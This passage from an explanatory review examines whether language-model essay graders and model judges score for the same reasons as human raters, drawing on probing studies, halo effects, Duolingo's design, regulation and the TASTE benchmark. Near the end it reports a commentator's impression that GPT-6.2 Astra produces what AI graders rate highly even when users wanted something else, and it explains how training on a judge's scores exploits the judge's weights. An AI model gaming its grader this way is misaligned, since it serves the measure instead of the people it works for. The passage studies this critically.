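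So the activations contain information that correlates with human scores, but it may not be about the qualities that the raters valued. On Kucia and colleagues' school essays, length correlated with human scores at 0.71, so a probe that detected only length would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.50. The BESTEP probes might rely partly on length or the number of errors, but this would be hard to determine with at most 30 responses per task.

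The models also made little use of the information when they scored. Their own scores had a median correlation of 0.41 with the human scores, equivalent to explaining about 17 percent of the variation. The signal usually weakened towards the last layer, which kept about two-thirds of the best $R^2$. In 14 of the 75 combinations of model and task, a probe on the last layer did worse than guessing the average. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that researchers consistently find such signals to be stronger in the middle layers than in the last, in other tasks as well as essay scoring, and that nobody knows why.

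### A direction for each criterion

BESTEP's raters use six criteria: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, spelling and punctuation, relevance to the task, and relevance of the argument. Four of them apply to each task. To test whether the models represent the criteria separately, Huang and colleagues needed essays that differed in only one criterion. They had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite each of 26 highly rated responses four times, making it worse on a different applicable criterion each time, for a total of 104 copies.

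For one response, the grammar copy begins "Three tour will be give", and the spelling copy has "What shoud I prepair". Two trained raters, working separately, compared each copy with its original, and each time both correctly named the criterion that Llama had made worse. The intended change was therefore easy to recognize, but it was not always the only change. For example, the spelling copy also lost capital letters at the start of sentences.

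The direction for criterion $c$ is the average difference between the originals and their copies:

$$d_c=\frac{\bar h_{\text{original}}-\bar h_{\text{copy},\,c}}{\lVert\bar h_{\text{original}}-\bar h_{\text{copy},\,c}\rVert}.$$

Dividing by the length of the difference gives every direction a length of 1. The grammar direction therefore points from bad grammar towards good grammar, as far as the copies isolate it. Cosine similarity then shows how alike two directions are. These are some of the results, after a correction for noise:

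| Criteria | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Argument relevance and grammar | −0.10 |
| Argument relevance and vocabulary | 0.31 |
| Cohesion and grammar | 0.39 |
| Grammar and vocabulary | 0.49 |
| Cohesion and vocabulary | 0.61 |
| Spelling and vocabulary | 0.98 |
| Spelling and grammar | 1.00 |

In the emails and essays, a criterion's direction was usually more similar to the same criterion's direction in other tasks than to the directions of other criteria in its own task. The models therefore kept the criteria partly separate in the emails and essays, but not in the short answers. The last two rows of the table come only from the short answers. Each direction there is based on five responses, and a misspelled word can easily look like a grammatical error, so the lack of separation may be due as much to the copies as to the models.

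### Steering the score

The next step was to see whether these directions affect the score. Huang and colleagues added a direction to the activations at one layer and measured the change in the model's expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities:

$$E=\sum_k k\,p_k.$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the expected score is 4.1. This measure detects small changes that wouldn't alter the score the model writes.

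The model was steered while it scored the worse copies. If it treats grammar and vocabulary as separate criteria, adding the grammar direction should raise the score of a copy with bad grammar more than adding the vocabulary direction. Five of the six directions raised the score of copies that were worse on their own criterion, by 0.17 to 0.36 points on average. But the matching direction raised scores by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, or 1.7 percent of the effect of steering. Among the seven models whose scores agreed best with human scores, the advantage was 0.011 points, or 1.9 percent. Noise in the directions may hide some of the advantage, but even for the most reliable quarter of the directions, the advantage was only about 8 percent.

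Huang and colleagues conclude that analytic criteria share one main control in base models and don't work independently, even when the models' scores agree fairly well with human scores.

### Would separate criteria pass this test?

The small advantage is weaker evidence than it seems, because a grader with completely separate criteria could produce it too. The invented content grader from earlier scores an essay as 0.8 × content + 0.2 × language. Take two copies of an essay, one with weaker content and one with weaker language, and raise each quality by 1:

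| | Copy with weaker content | Copy with weaker language |
|---|---|---|
| Content raised by 1 | +0.8 (matching) | +0.8 |
| Language raised by 1 | +0.2 | +0.2 (matching) |

The two matching changes add 0.5 points on average, and so do the two mismatched ones, so the matching advantage is zero. This is true even though the grader treats content and language separately and gives one four times the weight of the other, because a grader that adds up its criterion scores gives better content the same increase whatever else is wrong with the essay.

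Matching helps only if the grader gives more credit for repairing a weakness than for improving a strength. Analytic rubrics work this way near the top of the scale, because an essay with full marks for vocabulary can't gain any more for it. The worse copies came from highly rated responses, so their other qualities were already close to the top. The result is therefore evidence that the model doesn't score each criterion up to a maximum, as the rubric does, but it doesn't rule out that the model adds up separate qualities without a limit.

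Huang and colleagues made two further checks, but neither settles the matter. In the first, they removed the part that all the criteria's directions share, and what remained no longer raised the score. This could also happen in a model that adds up grammar and vocabulary with equal weights. If the shared part is roughly the average of the two directions, it means "better grammar and better vocabulary". Removing it from the grammar direction leaves "better grammar but worse vocabulary", which wouldn't change the total. In the second check, they took two criteria at a time and removed only the overlap between them. Both directions still raised the score by about equal amounts, but separate qualities would also do this in a grader that adds them up.

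A clearer test would have the model give a separate score for each criterion. If the model treats the criteria separately, the grammar direction should raise the grammar score more than the vocabulary score, whether or not the model later adds the scores together.

The result for argument relevance doesn't depend on matching, and it is better evidence of what drives the score. The direction for argument relevance was the least similar to the one for grammar, so the models seem to have distinguished a relevant argument from correct sentences. Yet adding it didn't detectably raise their scores (−0.08 points, 95 percent confidence interval −0.20 to 0.02). The other five criteria all had clearly positive effects. Spelling had the strongest effect, which resembles the model in the opening example, whose score depended on commas. But the direction for argument relevance comes from only 12 essays,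 and it may capture little more than the way Llama makes an argument irrelevant.

The models are also a poor stand-in for the graders that schools use. They are small and were not trained to follow instructions, so they may not apply the rubric at all when given a grading prompt. Their scores all had correlations below 0.8 with human scores. A larger model that has learned to follow a rubric might use the criteria quite differently.

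### Is this a halo effect?

If the criteria really do share a control, the models may be treating essays much as people do. Huang and colleagues note that their results may reflect the halo effect in human ratings, but they can't check this because the 75 responses have only holistic human scores. They didn't train the models on those scores, so any halo effect the models learned from people must have come from other text. The criteria could also share a control because good qualities go together in most writing.

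*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looks for a halo effect in models' scores, without examining the models' internals. When a model scored all the criteria in one reply, the scores reflected a common impression of the essay. Scoring each criterion in a separate request halved this effect, likely because a model writing a single reply can draw on its earlier scores when it gives the next one. A 5 for ideas can then pull up the score for organization, much as a suggested score pulled up the reviews of research papers. Separate requests remove that influence, but the model still processes the whole essay each time, so a general impression can still affect every criterion.

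The study doesn't show whether this halo is larger than that of trained human raters, because the result reversed when the researchers checked it another way.

### Signals that carry over between essay types

In *From Texts to Scores*, Zuo, You and colleagues (2026) probed eight language models on two collections of English essays and one of Portuguese essays. Like Huang and colleagues, they could read human scores from the models' activations with a simple probe. More flexible probes did only slightly better, and not consistently, so the simple probe recovered most of the information about the scores. That information was still present when they changed the grading prompt.

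Zuo and colleagues then tested probes on essays written for a different assignment with a different rubric. The signal partly carried over, so it can't depend entirely on the rubric's wording. It may represent a general sense of good writing, which would fit the shared control that Huang and colleagues propose. It may equally represent length or correct spelling, which earn higher scores on most assignments. The signal may not carry over everywhere, since *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports in its title that probes failed to carry over between collections of writing by language learners.

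The two studies of essay scoring also seem to disagree about where in the model the signal lies. Zuo and colleagues identified "essay scoring neurons", single activations that correlate strongly with the scores, and found them in deeper layers for longer essays. Huang and colleagues compared three tasks and found that the signal for the shortest was among the two latest to peak in 23 of 25 models. But any one of three tasks would be among the last two about two-thirds of the time by chance, and most of the models had no reliable signal for the short answers, so the two studies may not contradict each other.

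Zuo and colleagues also report that intervening on these neurons affects how the models behave, which is better evidence that the models use them than a correlation would be. This result doesn't show which quality of the essay the neurons respond to. Counterfactual essays could help identify it. A researcher could train a probe on ordinary essays and apply it to copies with their sentences shuffled. If the predicted score barely changed, the probe's predictions would depend on something other than organization, however well they matched the human scores.

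## When do different reasons harm students, and what can limit the harm?

A model that grades for different reasons than a teacher can harm students when someone acts on those reasons, or when an essay is unusual enough that weighing its qualities differently changes the score. If a student gets the mark a teacher would have given and sees nothing else, the different reasons do no harm.

### Revising and teaching for the grader

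Students revise towards whatever raises their score. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo raised scores for corrected errors far more than it lowered them for shuffled sentences. A student who tested drafts on it would learn to proofread but have little reason to work on the order of ideas, even if the teacher cared more about organization.

A scoring system can affect whole classes when teachers plan lessons around it. AI scores every answer on the Duolingo English Test, an online exam that universities use for admissions. Duolingo's *Scoring Guide for Teachers* (2026) suggests using the scoring criteria to decide what to work on. For writing, the criteria are content, coherence, grammar and vocabulary. The guide also explains that the AI analyzes many features that act as "clues" to ability, rather than judging writing as a human rater does.

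Lessons on the criteria help students, but lessons on the clues used to judge those criteria may not. According to Duolingo's *DET technical manual* (2025), one clue to vocabulary is the share of words at level C1 or above on the European scale of language proficiency, where C2 is the top. A student can memorize fifty such words in a week without learning when to use them.

The evidence for this harm is indirect. Experts who tried to fool e-rater mostly succeeded, and a stock sentence about being respectful raised scores in Walsh and Ivan's tests. But none of these studies followed students who spent a term writing for a model grader.

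### When AI polishes the prose

Essays with good language usually have good content too, but they may not when a chatbot has rewritten the student's sentences without changing the ideas. Many figures for agreement between models and human graders come from the ASAP and TOEFL essays, which date from before chatbots, when students wrote their own sentences.

Take the two invented graders with opposite weights, and suppose that half the students, strong and weak alike, use a chatbot that brings their language rating to 1.5. The correlation between content and language falls from 0.7 to 0.34, and the correlation between the two graders' scores falls from 0.88 to 0.70. For some pairs of students the order reverses:

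| | Content | Language | Content grader's score | Language grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student who writes alone | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Student who uses the chatbot | −1.0 | 1.5 | −0.50 | 1.00 |

If every student used the chatbot, only content would still vary, so the two graders would rank the essays identically. But a one-point difference in content would change the language grader's score by only 0.2, so fairly small random errors could change its ranking.

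When Wang and colleagues gave six model graders essays rewritten in more complex language, all six responded to this kind of polish. But polished prose may well impress people too.

### Students with an unusual mix of strengths

English learners often have better ideas than their sentences suggest. Suppose they make up a tenth of the students, and their language ratings are 1 point lower than those of other students with equally good content. The content grader then scores them 0.2 points lower, and the language grader 0.8 points lower. Yet across all students, the correlation between the two graders' scores drops only from 0.88 to 0.87. Someone checking overall agreement would miss the problem unless they also compared the two graders' average scores for English learners.

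*Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) found that language models with well-designed prompts came close to the accuracy of a traditional scoring system, but that both differed from human raters in how they scored English learners. The traditional system's gaps were larger overall, while the language models' gaps were subtler. Gaps like these don't show which quality of the essays caused them, or whether the model or the human raters were unfair. The experiment by Jadhav and colleagues is more specific about the cause, because it found that rewriting essays with non-native phrasing lowered their scores.

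Such a penalty is easier to defend on an English test than on a history essay, where a student who argues well in a second language would lose marks for something the course doesn't teach.

Duolingo looks for unfair questions by comparing people from different backgrounds who have the same estimated proficiency. This can identify a question that is unusually hard for one group. It is worse at detecting an error that lowers the group's scores on every writing task, because the error would also lower their estimated proficiency.

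### When is a good predictor enough?

It may be reasonable to ignore a grader's reasons if people use the scores only to rank essays, and new essays come from the same kinds of students writing under the same conditions. In that case, a model that has predicted human scores well should keep doing so. Schools don't usually ask human raters to prove that their reasons match. E-rater, even though it relies on proxies, could replace one of two human raters with little loss in how well the scores tracked students' course writing.

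On this view, the best grader is the most accurate one, which need not be a language model. Kim, Mozer and colleagues (2025) found in *ChatGPT vs. Machine Learning* that trained machine-learning methods consistently beat language models at predicting writing quality, though the language models did well at sorting essays into categories. Language models have improved since then.

Some uses meet these conditions. A testing company could use a model to pick out weak, middling and strong essays for training new raters. A school could use one to flag marks that look like mistakes, since a teacher would then reread the essay and the student would never see the model's reasons. In both cases, students gain nothing by writing for the model.

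Different reasons can also mislead research on teaching, even though only group averages matter there. Suppose a new course improves students' content by 0.5 and doesn't change their language. The content grader's scores would rise by 0.4 and the language grader's by 0.1, so researchers who relied on the language grader might conclude that the course barely works. They couldn't have predicted this from the graders' close agreement before the trial, because the course changed the usual relationship between content and language.

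Most grading fails these conditions more obviously. Students adjust their writing after seeing their marks, and applicants prepare for admissions tests. With a cutoff, a small difference in weights can also decide whether an applicant with an unusual mix of strengths is accepted, even if the ranking works well for everyone else.

### Scoring each criterion separately

The simplest safeguard is to ask the model for a separate score on each criterion and let the school decide how much each one counts toward the total. This works only if each score reflects its own criterion, so that misspellings, for example, don't also lower the score for ideas.

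Making a separate request for each criterion reduces this halo effect but doesn't remove it. Huang and colleagues recommend testing whether a grader can control its criteria independently before treating the labels on its scores as separately meaningful. Their evidence is a reason to run this test on a school's grader, but it comes from small base models and so doesn't predict the result.

A clear rubric can also help, as it did for Mixtral in the study by Wu and colleagues, but it can't stop the model from responding to things outside the rubric.

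### Limiting each feature to one part of the score

The Duolingo English Test divides writing into parts, and any rating from a language model can affect the final score only through its own part. Madnani, Mulcaire and Cai (2026) justify this design in *Scoring Writing & Speaking on the Duolingo English Test* by arguing that scoring directly with deep learning "cedes both control and verifiability". Huang and colleagues also summarize the design.

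Duolingo publishes an example of an automated feature for each part:

| Part of the writing score | Example of a feature |
|---|---|
| Content | Cosine similarity between the vectors for the question and the answer |
| Coherence | A rating from 0 to 6 by a language model trained on experts' ratings |
| Vocabulary | The share of words at level C1 or above |
| Grammar | How deeply phrases and clauses nest inside each other, averaged over the sentences |

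The design limits how much harm one flawed feature can do, while a model that scores the essay directly has no such limit. Suppose each of the four parts has a weight of 0.25, and the model that rates coherence partly responds to grammar, raising its rating by 0.4 for every point of grammar. Grammar then has a total weight of 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.35, which is more than Duolingo would intend. Even if the coherence rating measured only grammar, that total would be 0.5.

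Even with this design, the features in the table are still proxes in Page's sense. An answer that restates the question will have a vector close to the question's, and a tangled sentence can have a deeper structure than a clear one. Duolingo combines many features, so none of these decides the score alone, and it gives very low scores to answers that are off topic or repeat themselves.

The manual's evidence that the scorer applies the same priorities as human raters is weak. In an evaluation on 2,460 test sessions, the automated writing scores correlated with human ratings at 0.85, and human ratings correlated with each other at 0.87. Duolingo concludes that its scorers use the same parts of writing and speaking as human raters and give them the same weights, but scores from graders with opposite weights can correlate at 0.88. The teachers' guide says the AI agreed with humans "about 85%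 of the time". If that figure comes from the same evaluation, it is a mistake, because a correlation of 0.85 doesn't mean that 85 percent of the scores matched.

Duolingo is well placed to produce better evidence because its design makes it possible to measure how much each part contributes to a score. It could have people rate the parts separately, then compare the human weights with its own. The halo effect would make the human weights harder to measure accurately, but the comparison would at least test the claim directly.

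Cushing (2025), in *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, argues that a commitment to automated scoring and automated question-writing limits how fully a test like Duolingo's can represent academic language ability. ETS published the report and owns the competing TOEFL, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, the point seems right to the extent that a feature-based scorer can reward only the qualities someone has built a feature for. Universities can partly make up for this by reading the writing sample that Duolingo sends with the scores.

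### A transparent formula on top of a language model

Another option is to have the language model answer narrow questions about an essay and use a published formula to turn the answers into a score. For example, the model might report how many reasons the essay supports with a detail and whether the essay answers an objection. Older programs couldn't answer such questions reliably. The formula might then give one point for each supported reason, up to three, and one point for answering an objection.

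This guarantees that part of the explanation is faithful. If a student asks why the essay got 3 points, the explanation "two supported reasons and an answer to an objection" describes exactly how the formula calculated the score. A teacher can also check whether the essay contains two supported reasons, which is much easier than checking whether it deserves a 4.

However, the language model's answers can be wrong for the same hidden reasons as before. If polished prose makes the model more likely to count a reason as supported, language affects the score through every feature, even though the formula doesn't include it. Counterfactual essays can test each feature separately for this effect, by correcting an essay's grammar and checking whether the count of supported reasons changes.

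The best evidence for this approach comes from Walsh and Ivan, who tested a grader with this design and found that length and moderate misspelling had little effect on its scores. But they didn't compare it with the same models scoring answers directly, so some of that robustness may come from the models rather than the design. The grader's weights also come from a regression on human ratings, which makes them uncertain when features are correlated. Experts can set the weights by judgment instead, although the scores may then agree less closely with human ones.

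### Having a person set the final mark

Schools often promise that a teacher will decide the final grade. This helps less if the teacher sees only the model's score and rationale, because the teacher then can't tell whether the rationale accurately describes the essay.

An instructor who still reads every essay loses much of the time that AI grading would save. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, considers an instructor who reads fifty 1,500-word essays and writes 200 words of feedback on each, a total of 85,000 words for one assignment. If AI drafts the feedback and the instructor still reads every essay, AI takes over only 10,000 of those words. Writing is slower than reading, so the share of time saved is larger than the share of words, but the instructor also has to check the drafts. Instructors will be tempted to skim the essays and approve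 the marks.

A teacher who sees the model's score before marking an essay may look for reasons to support it. In Preiss and Yang's study, a suggested score influenced the models that reviewed research papers. Teachers can avoid this influence by marking the essay first, but the model then serves only as a second reader and saves no marking time.

As a compromise, teachers could save time by reading only the essays whose scores depend most on how content and language are weighted. In the invented example, content and language scores differ by 1.25 or more in only five or six essays in a class of 50. A model that scored the two separately could pick out those essays. This would work only if its content scores measured content. If the quality of the language influenced them (a halo effect), the two scores would be closer together, and the model would miss essays that need a second look.

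Teachers who set the final mark themselves but pass on a model's comments would still be telling students to improve whatever those comments address. Copeland, a quality assurance manager at a business school, argues that students come to university partly for their instructor's expertise and lose it when a model drafts the comments. They may also lose confidence in the marks, since the studies Copeland cites found that students often distrust AI as a grader.

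### What testing standards require

The 2014 edition of the joint *Standards* calls for more than a high QWK. Organizations that score complex answers by computer should document what answers at each score level are like and give both a theoretical and an empirical basis for the algorithm. The commentary calls for a rationale that links the scores to the construct, research such as agreement rates with human raters, and evidence that the algorithm doesn't introduce bias against particular groups.

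The *Standards* predates current language models. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024) describes the advice on automated scoring in the *Standards* as best practice for early applications of AI, and connects the principles of validity, reliability and fairness with newer ones from AI ethics. Burstein and LaFlair both work for Duolingo. Casabianca and colleagues at ETS argue that generative models need more extensive evidence than older scoring programs, largely because people can't inspect how these models arrive at a score.

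*Responsible AI for Test Equity and Quality* (2024), a case study of the Duolingo test, presents validation as a chain of inferences. One inference is that scores are attributable to the construct the test is meant to measure. Supporting it requires evidence about what affects the scores, such as feature analyses and counterfactual essays.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act lists systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes or decide admissions as high-risk. The main obligations for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has postponed them to December 2, 2027. The obligations, which include risk management, data governance and human oversight, haven't changed. Separate rules on telling people when they are interacting with AI took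 effect on August 2, 2026, so a chatbot that discusses essays with students may already have to comply with those.

According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, an organization that repurposes a third-party AI system for a high-risk use takes on a provider's obligations. A university that builds its own grader from a general-purpose chatbot could therefore have to meet requirements written mainly for software companies.

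The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which a provider might try to demonstrate with agreement figures alone. It doesn't require a grader to have the same reasons as a teacher, but three other provisions relate more closely to reasons. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The people who oversee a system must be able to interpret and override its output, and must stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. And people significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rationale that the model wrote after the score might satisfy the student even if it isn't a true account of the decision.

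Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement has only given lawmakers more time. Schools in the EU can use model graders before the main high-risk obligations apply in December 2027, so until then it is largely up to schools and exam boards to ask providers for evidence beyond agreement with human scores.

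## What do these findings mean for language models used as judges outside education?

A model judge is a language model that evaluates any type of output, and a model grader is one kind of model judge. Outside schools, much of the output that model judges evaluate comes from other models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), for example, compares 24 models by having model judges assess their behavior in 904 scenarios, some with conflicting instructions.

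Developers also use judges to filter data. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used one to prepare the test in *TASTE*, which measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 proposals for each question, then used the same model as a judge to help narrow them down to three. A judge can also supply the reward in training. A model writes several answers, the judge scores them, and training makes answers like the highest-scoring ones more likely.

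Researchers usually check these judges the same way they check essay graders, by comparing their verdicts with human ones. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But the two invented graders with opposite weights would agree on 84 percent of pairs, so agreement at this level doesn't show what a judge's reasons are any more than a high QWK does.

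### Selecting good answers and training for them

A judge that weights qualities differently from the person it replaces does much less harm when it picks from existing answers than when a model trains on its scores. For example, the judge could be the language grader (0.2 × content + 0.8 × language) and the person could be the content grader (0.8 × content + 0.2 × language). Their scores correlate at 0.88 on ordinary texts.

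Suppose a developer has ten ordinary answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. If scores follow a bell curve, that answer will be 1.46 points above average on the judge's scores and 0.88 × 1.46 = 1.29 points above average on the person's. An answer chosen by the person would have been 1.46 points above average on the person's scores, so using the judge loses only about 12 percent of the improvement.

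A model in training isn't limited to the usual combinations of content and language. It can improve either one alone. Suppose it raises content by $c$ and language by $l$, and the effort this takes is $\sqrt{c^2+l^2}$. Both qualities are then equally cheap to improve. With one unit of effort, the model gets the highest score from the judge by improving the two in proportion to the judge's weights, which means raising content by 0.24 and language by 0.97. The gains are

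$$\text{judge: }\sqrt{0.2^2+0.8^2}=0.82,\qquad \text{person: }\frac{0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8}{\sqrt{0.2^2+0.8^2}}=0.39.$$

The person's gain is 47 percent of the judge's. The two graders' scores would correlate at 0.47 if content and language were unrelated. The figures match because training can break the usual link between content and language.

The exact loss depends on the assumptions that both graders add up the qualities with fixed weights, that neither quality has a maximum, and that improving one doesn't affect the other. If content takes twice as much effort to improve as language, the gain in the judge's score barely changes (0.81), but the gain in the person's score falls to 0.25. If better reasoning also produces clearer sentences, the person loses less. The person's score rises in all these cases because both graders reward good language. It could fall if the judge rewarded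 something that the person dislikes, such as padding.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes something like this in GPT-6.2 Astra, which seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. This is a commentator's impression, and it doesn't establish that training on a judge's scores caused this behavior.

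### Position, length and strictness

Zheng and colleagues also found that judges could favor an answer because of where it appeared in the prompt or because it was longer. The effect of position is easier to test because position shouldn't matter, whereas a preference for longer answers is hard to interpret because they often cover more.

When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the probability a model gave to each one changed by an average of 25 percentage points for Qwen3.7-Max and 4 for Fable 5. Asking again in the same order also moved Qwen's probability by 16 points and Fable 5's by 4, so some of the change had nothing to do with position. Position bias therefore seems to have almost disappeared in Fable 5, while Qwen still has some. Models that changed more when the order changed also tended to agree less with the experts (a correlation of −0.46), even though the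 researchers had averaged the results from the two orders.

A bias can even raise a judge's agreement with experts if the test has the same bias. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, describe a test in which a judge picks the better of two items, such as brand designs or books, and experts supply the correct answers. The better item was originally on the same side in 91.6 percent of pairs, so a judge that always chose that side would have agreed with the experts that often without looking at the items. The researchers fixed this by assigning the sides at random, and they also removed clues from the file names.

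Judges can also disagree because one is stricter. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), three judges read the same answers from two small models and decided whether each answer contained a refusal, a warning of danger or advice to be careful. GPT-6.1 Sol found at least one of these in 48.8 percent of the answers, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 36.8 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 26.2 percent. The researchers had predicted that every pair of judges would agree on at least 85 percent of the answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude agreed on only 77 percent.

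The two judges differed on 23 percent of the answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol answered yes 22.6 percentage points more often, so almost every disagreement must have been an answer that GPT-6.1 Sol counted as a warning and Claude didn't. The judges may have applied the same criterion with different thresholds, like the essay grader that scored grammar a point too low. Even so, a study that used only GPT-6.1 Sol would report nearly twice as many warnings as one that used only Claude.

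### When the experts disagree

The argument about correlated qualities applies to any judge, but the human standard is often much weaker outside education. Large essay tests have trained raters and established rubrics. The human raters' scores correlated at 0.72 on the two ASAP tasks that Mathew and colleagues used. Many other judging tasks have no trained raters, and people may disagree about what makes an answer good.

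The TASTE experiment shows how weak the human standard can be. Baig and colleagues recruited ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 with a rubric, in about six minutes. They then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Before the discussion, when two researchers each had a preference between two proposals, they agreed only 53 percent of the time. If those comparisons were typical, the correlation between the researchers' scores would be about 0.09.

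To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least 2 points apart and was strongly confident about after the discussion. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the recorded preferences 77 percent of the time. They also give a figure of 83 percent, based on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

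A judge could score higher than either figure. Suppose one proposal in each pair is truly better, and the recorded preferences and the other researchers' scores are wrong equally often and independently of each other. If each were right 87 percent of the time, they would agree on 77 percent of pairs, and a perfect judge would match the recorded preferences 87 percent of the time.

The best of 19 models, Fable 5, matched them 60 percent of the time, and the worst matched them 41 percent. Most of this spread could be chance. The 19 scores average 52 percent, and their standard deviation of about 5 points is what guessing on 92 pairs would produce. The best of 19 independent guessers would reach about 60 percent on average. Some further evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48 to 60 percent between low and the highest reasoning effort, and the same change raised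 it from 46 to 58 percent when it scored the proposals one at a time. None of the other four models tested this way improved in both formats.

The way Baig and colleagues produced the proposals may have made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 had already helped discard proposals it rated as weak, so few pairs would have contained one that a similar model could easily reject. The researchers may still have seen large differences among the remaining proposals.

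### What the models and the experts preferred

TASTE also provides evidence about the judges' reasons. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more tractable (likely to be finished by two people in four months) and which was more novel. They then correlated these ratings with the model's own choices and with the experts' choices. In each cell, the correlation with the model's choices comes before the correlation with the experts' choices:

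| | Importance | Tractability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.75 / 0.23 | −0.34 / −0.36 | 0.12 / 0.36 |
| Opus 5 | 0.83 / 0.07 | −0.32 / −0.41 | −0.22 / 0.39 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.74 / 0.09 | −0.42 / −0.40 | −0.04 / 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 / 0.07 | −0.28 / −0.29 | −0.01 / 0.36 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.70 / 0.18 | −0.44 / −0.42 | 0.03 / 0.40 |

The models chose the proposals they rated as more important, but those ratings had little to do with the experts' choices. The experts tended to choose the proposals the models rated as more novel, but novelty had almost no relationship to the models' own choices. So the models' novelty ratings captured something related to the experts' preferences, and the models made little use of it when choosing. Similarly, the activations of the base models that scored English tests contained more information about the human scores than the models' own scores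 reflected.

These correlations don't prove that the experts valued novelty itself. The experts may have liked something that often comes with it, such as ambition, which could also explain why they tended to prefer less tractable proposals. The correlations are also imprecise, because four of the proposals appear in ten pairs each.

A second difference concerns how well each proposal answered its question. The researchers and the models had the same rubric, with an instruction not to focus on this. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, 42 percent of the models' justifications rested mainly on which one answered it better, compared with only 5 percent when the proposals answered different questions. Fable 5 classified the justifications, including its own.

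Baig and colleagues then hid the question, much as an erasure test removes part of an essay. On the 18 pairs with a shared question, the average accuracy of five models rose from 29 to 47 percent, a gain of about three pairs, but this was still no better than guessing. The models' justifications were a useful guide to what influenced their choices here, whereas the story judges' justifications seldom mentioned the labels that had swayed them.

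Oddly, the models did worse than chance when they could see the question. One researcher's comments suggest a reason. The researcher disliked a proposal for "just executing the prompt" and thought it lacked novelty. If others felt the same way, the experts may have penalized proposals for answering the question directly, while the models may have favored them for it.

The judge that filtered the proposals was also given different instructions than the researchers were. It was warned that proposals that drift away from the question "score terribly", so it may have discarded some for a fault that the researchers were told not to focus on.

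The experts didn't all have the same reasons either. Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 23 percent, the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would work. In 21 percent, they differed over how to judge or combine importance, tractability and novelty. Another 17 percent arose because one researcher misread the proposal, and a model judge shouldn't try to reproduce those disagreements.

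### Do rubrics, examples and tools improve a judge?

Baig and colleagues also varied what the judges saw. Some prompts included the researchers' rubric, some included examples of the researchers' scores and comments, and some included both. The table shows how often each model agreed with the experts, in percent:

| | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46 | 60 | 54 | 59 |
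| Opus 5 | 46 | 51 | 35 | 41 |
| Opus 4.8 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 48 | 53 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 58 | 59 | 65 | 66 |

With the rubric alone, the average rose from 47 to 55 percent, and all five models improved at least slightly. Each figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the rubric probably helped, but it is unclear by how much.

Kimi K3's 66 percent, the highest figure in the table, comes from a prompt with examples. But models that saw examples often justified their choices with simple rules about what a particular researcher liked. One justification described a researcher who marks down ideas that rely heavily on synthetic data and saves rare 4s for concrete security measurements and training work. Such rules may predict that researcher's scores without any judgment of whether the project is worth doing, much as Mixtral's keywords predicted science scores.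 Baig and colleagues therefore used the rubric without examples in their main test, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 agreed more with the experts with examples than without.

Tools can raise agreement for a similar reason. In *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026), ten models judged how innovative papers from six scientific fields were. They generally did better with a structured procedure and nine tools for looking up bibliographic data than with no tools or an ordinary web search, though GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception. However, the researchers took the correct answers from an index they calculated from data about the papers, not from experts' reasons for admiring them. The tools may have brought the models' answers closer to that index without improving their judgment of the research.

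Some tasks allow a test that doesn't depend on agreement. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Human experts worked on the same problems. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each problem (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

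This doesn't contradict the TASTE results, because designing experiments for a set problem is different from choosing which project to pursue. But it does mean a model's poor agreement with experts about proposals isn't evidence of poor research judgment in general. Sherburn scored what the experiments achieved, so a model could do better than the experts, whereas in TASTE any departure from the experts' recorded preferences counts as an error.
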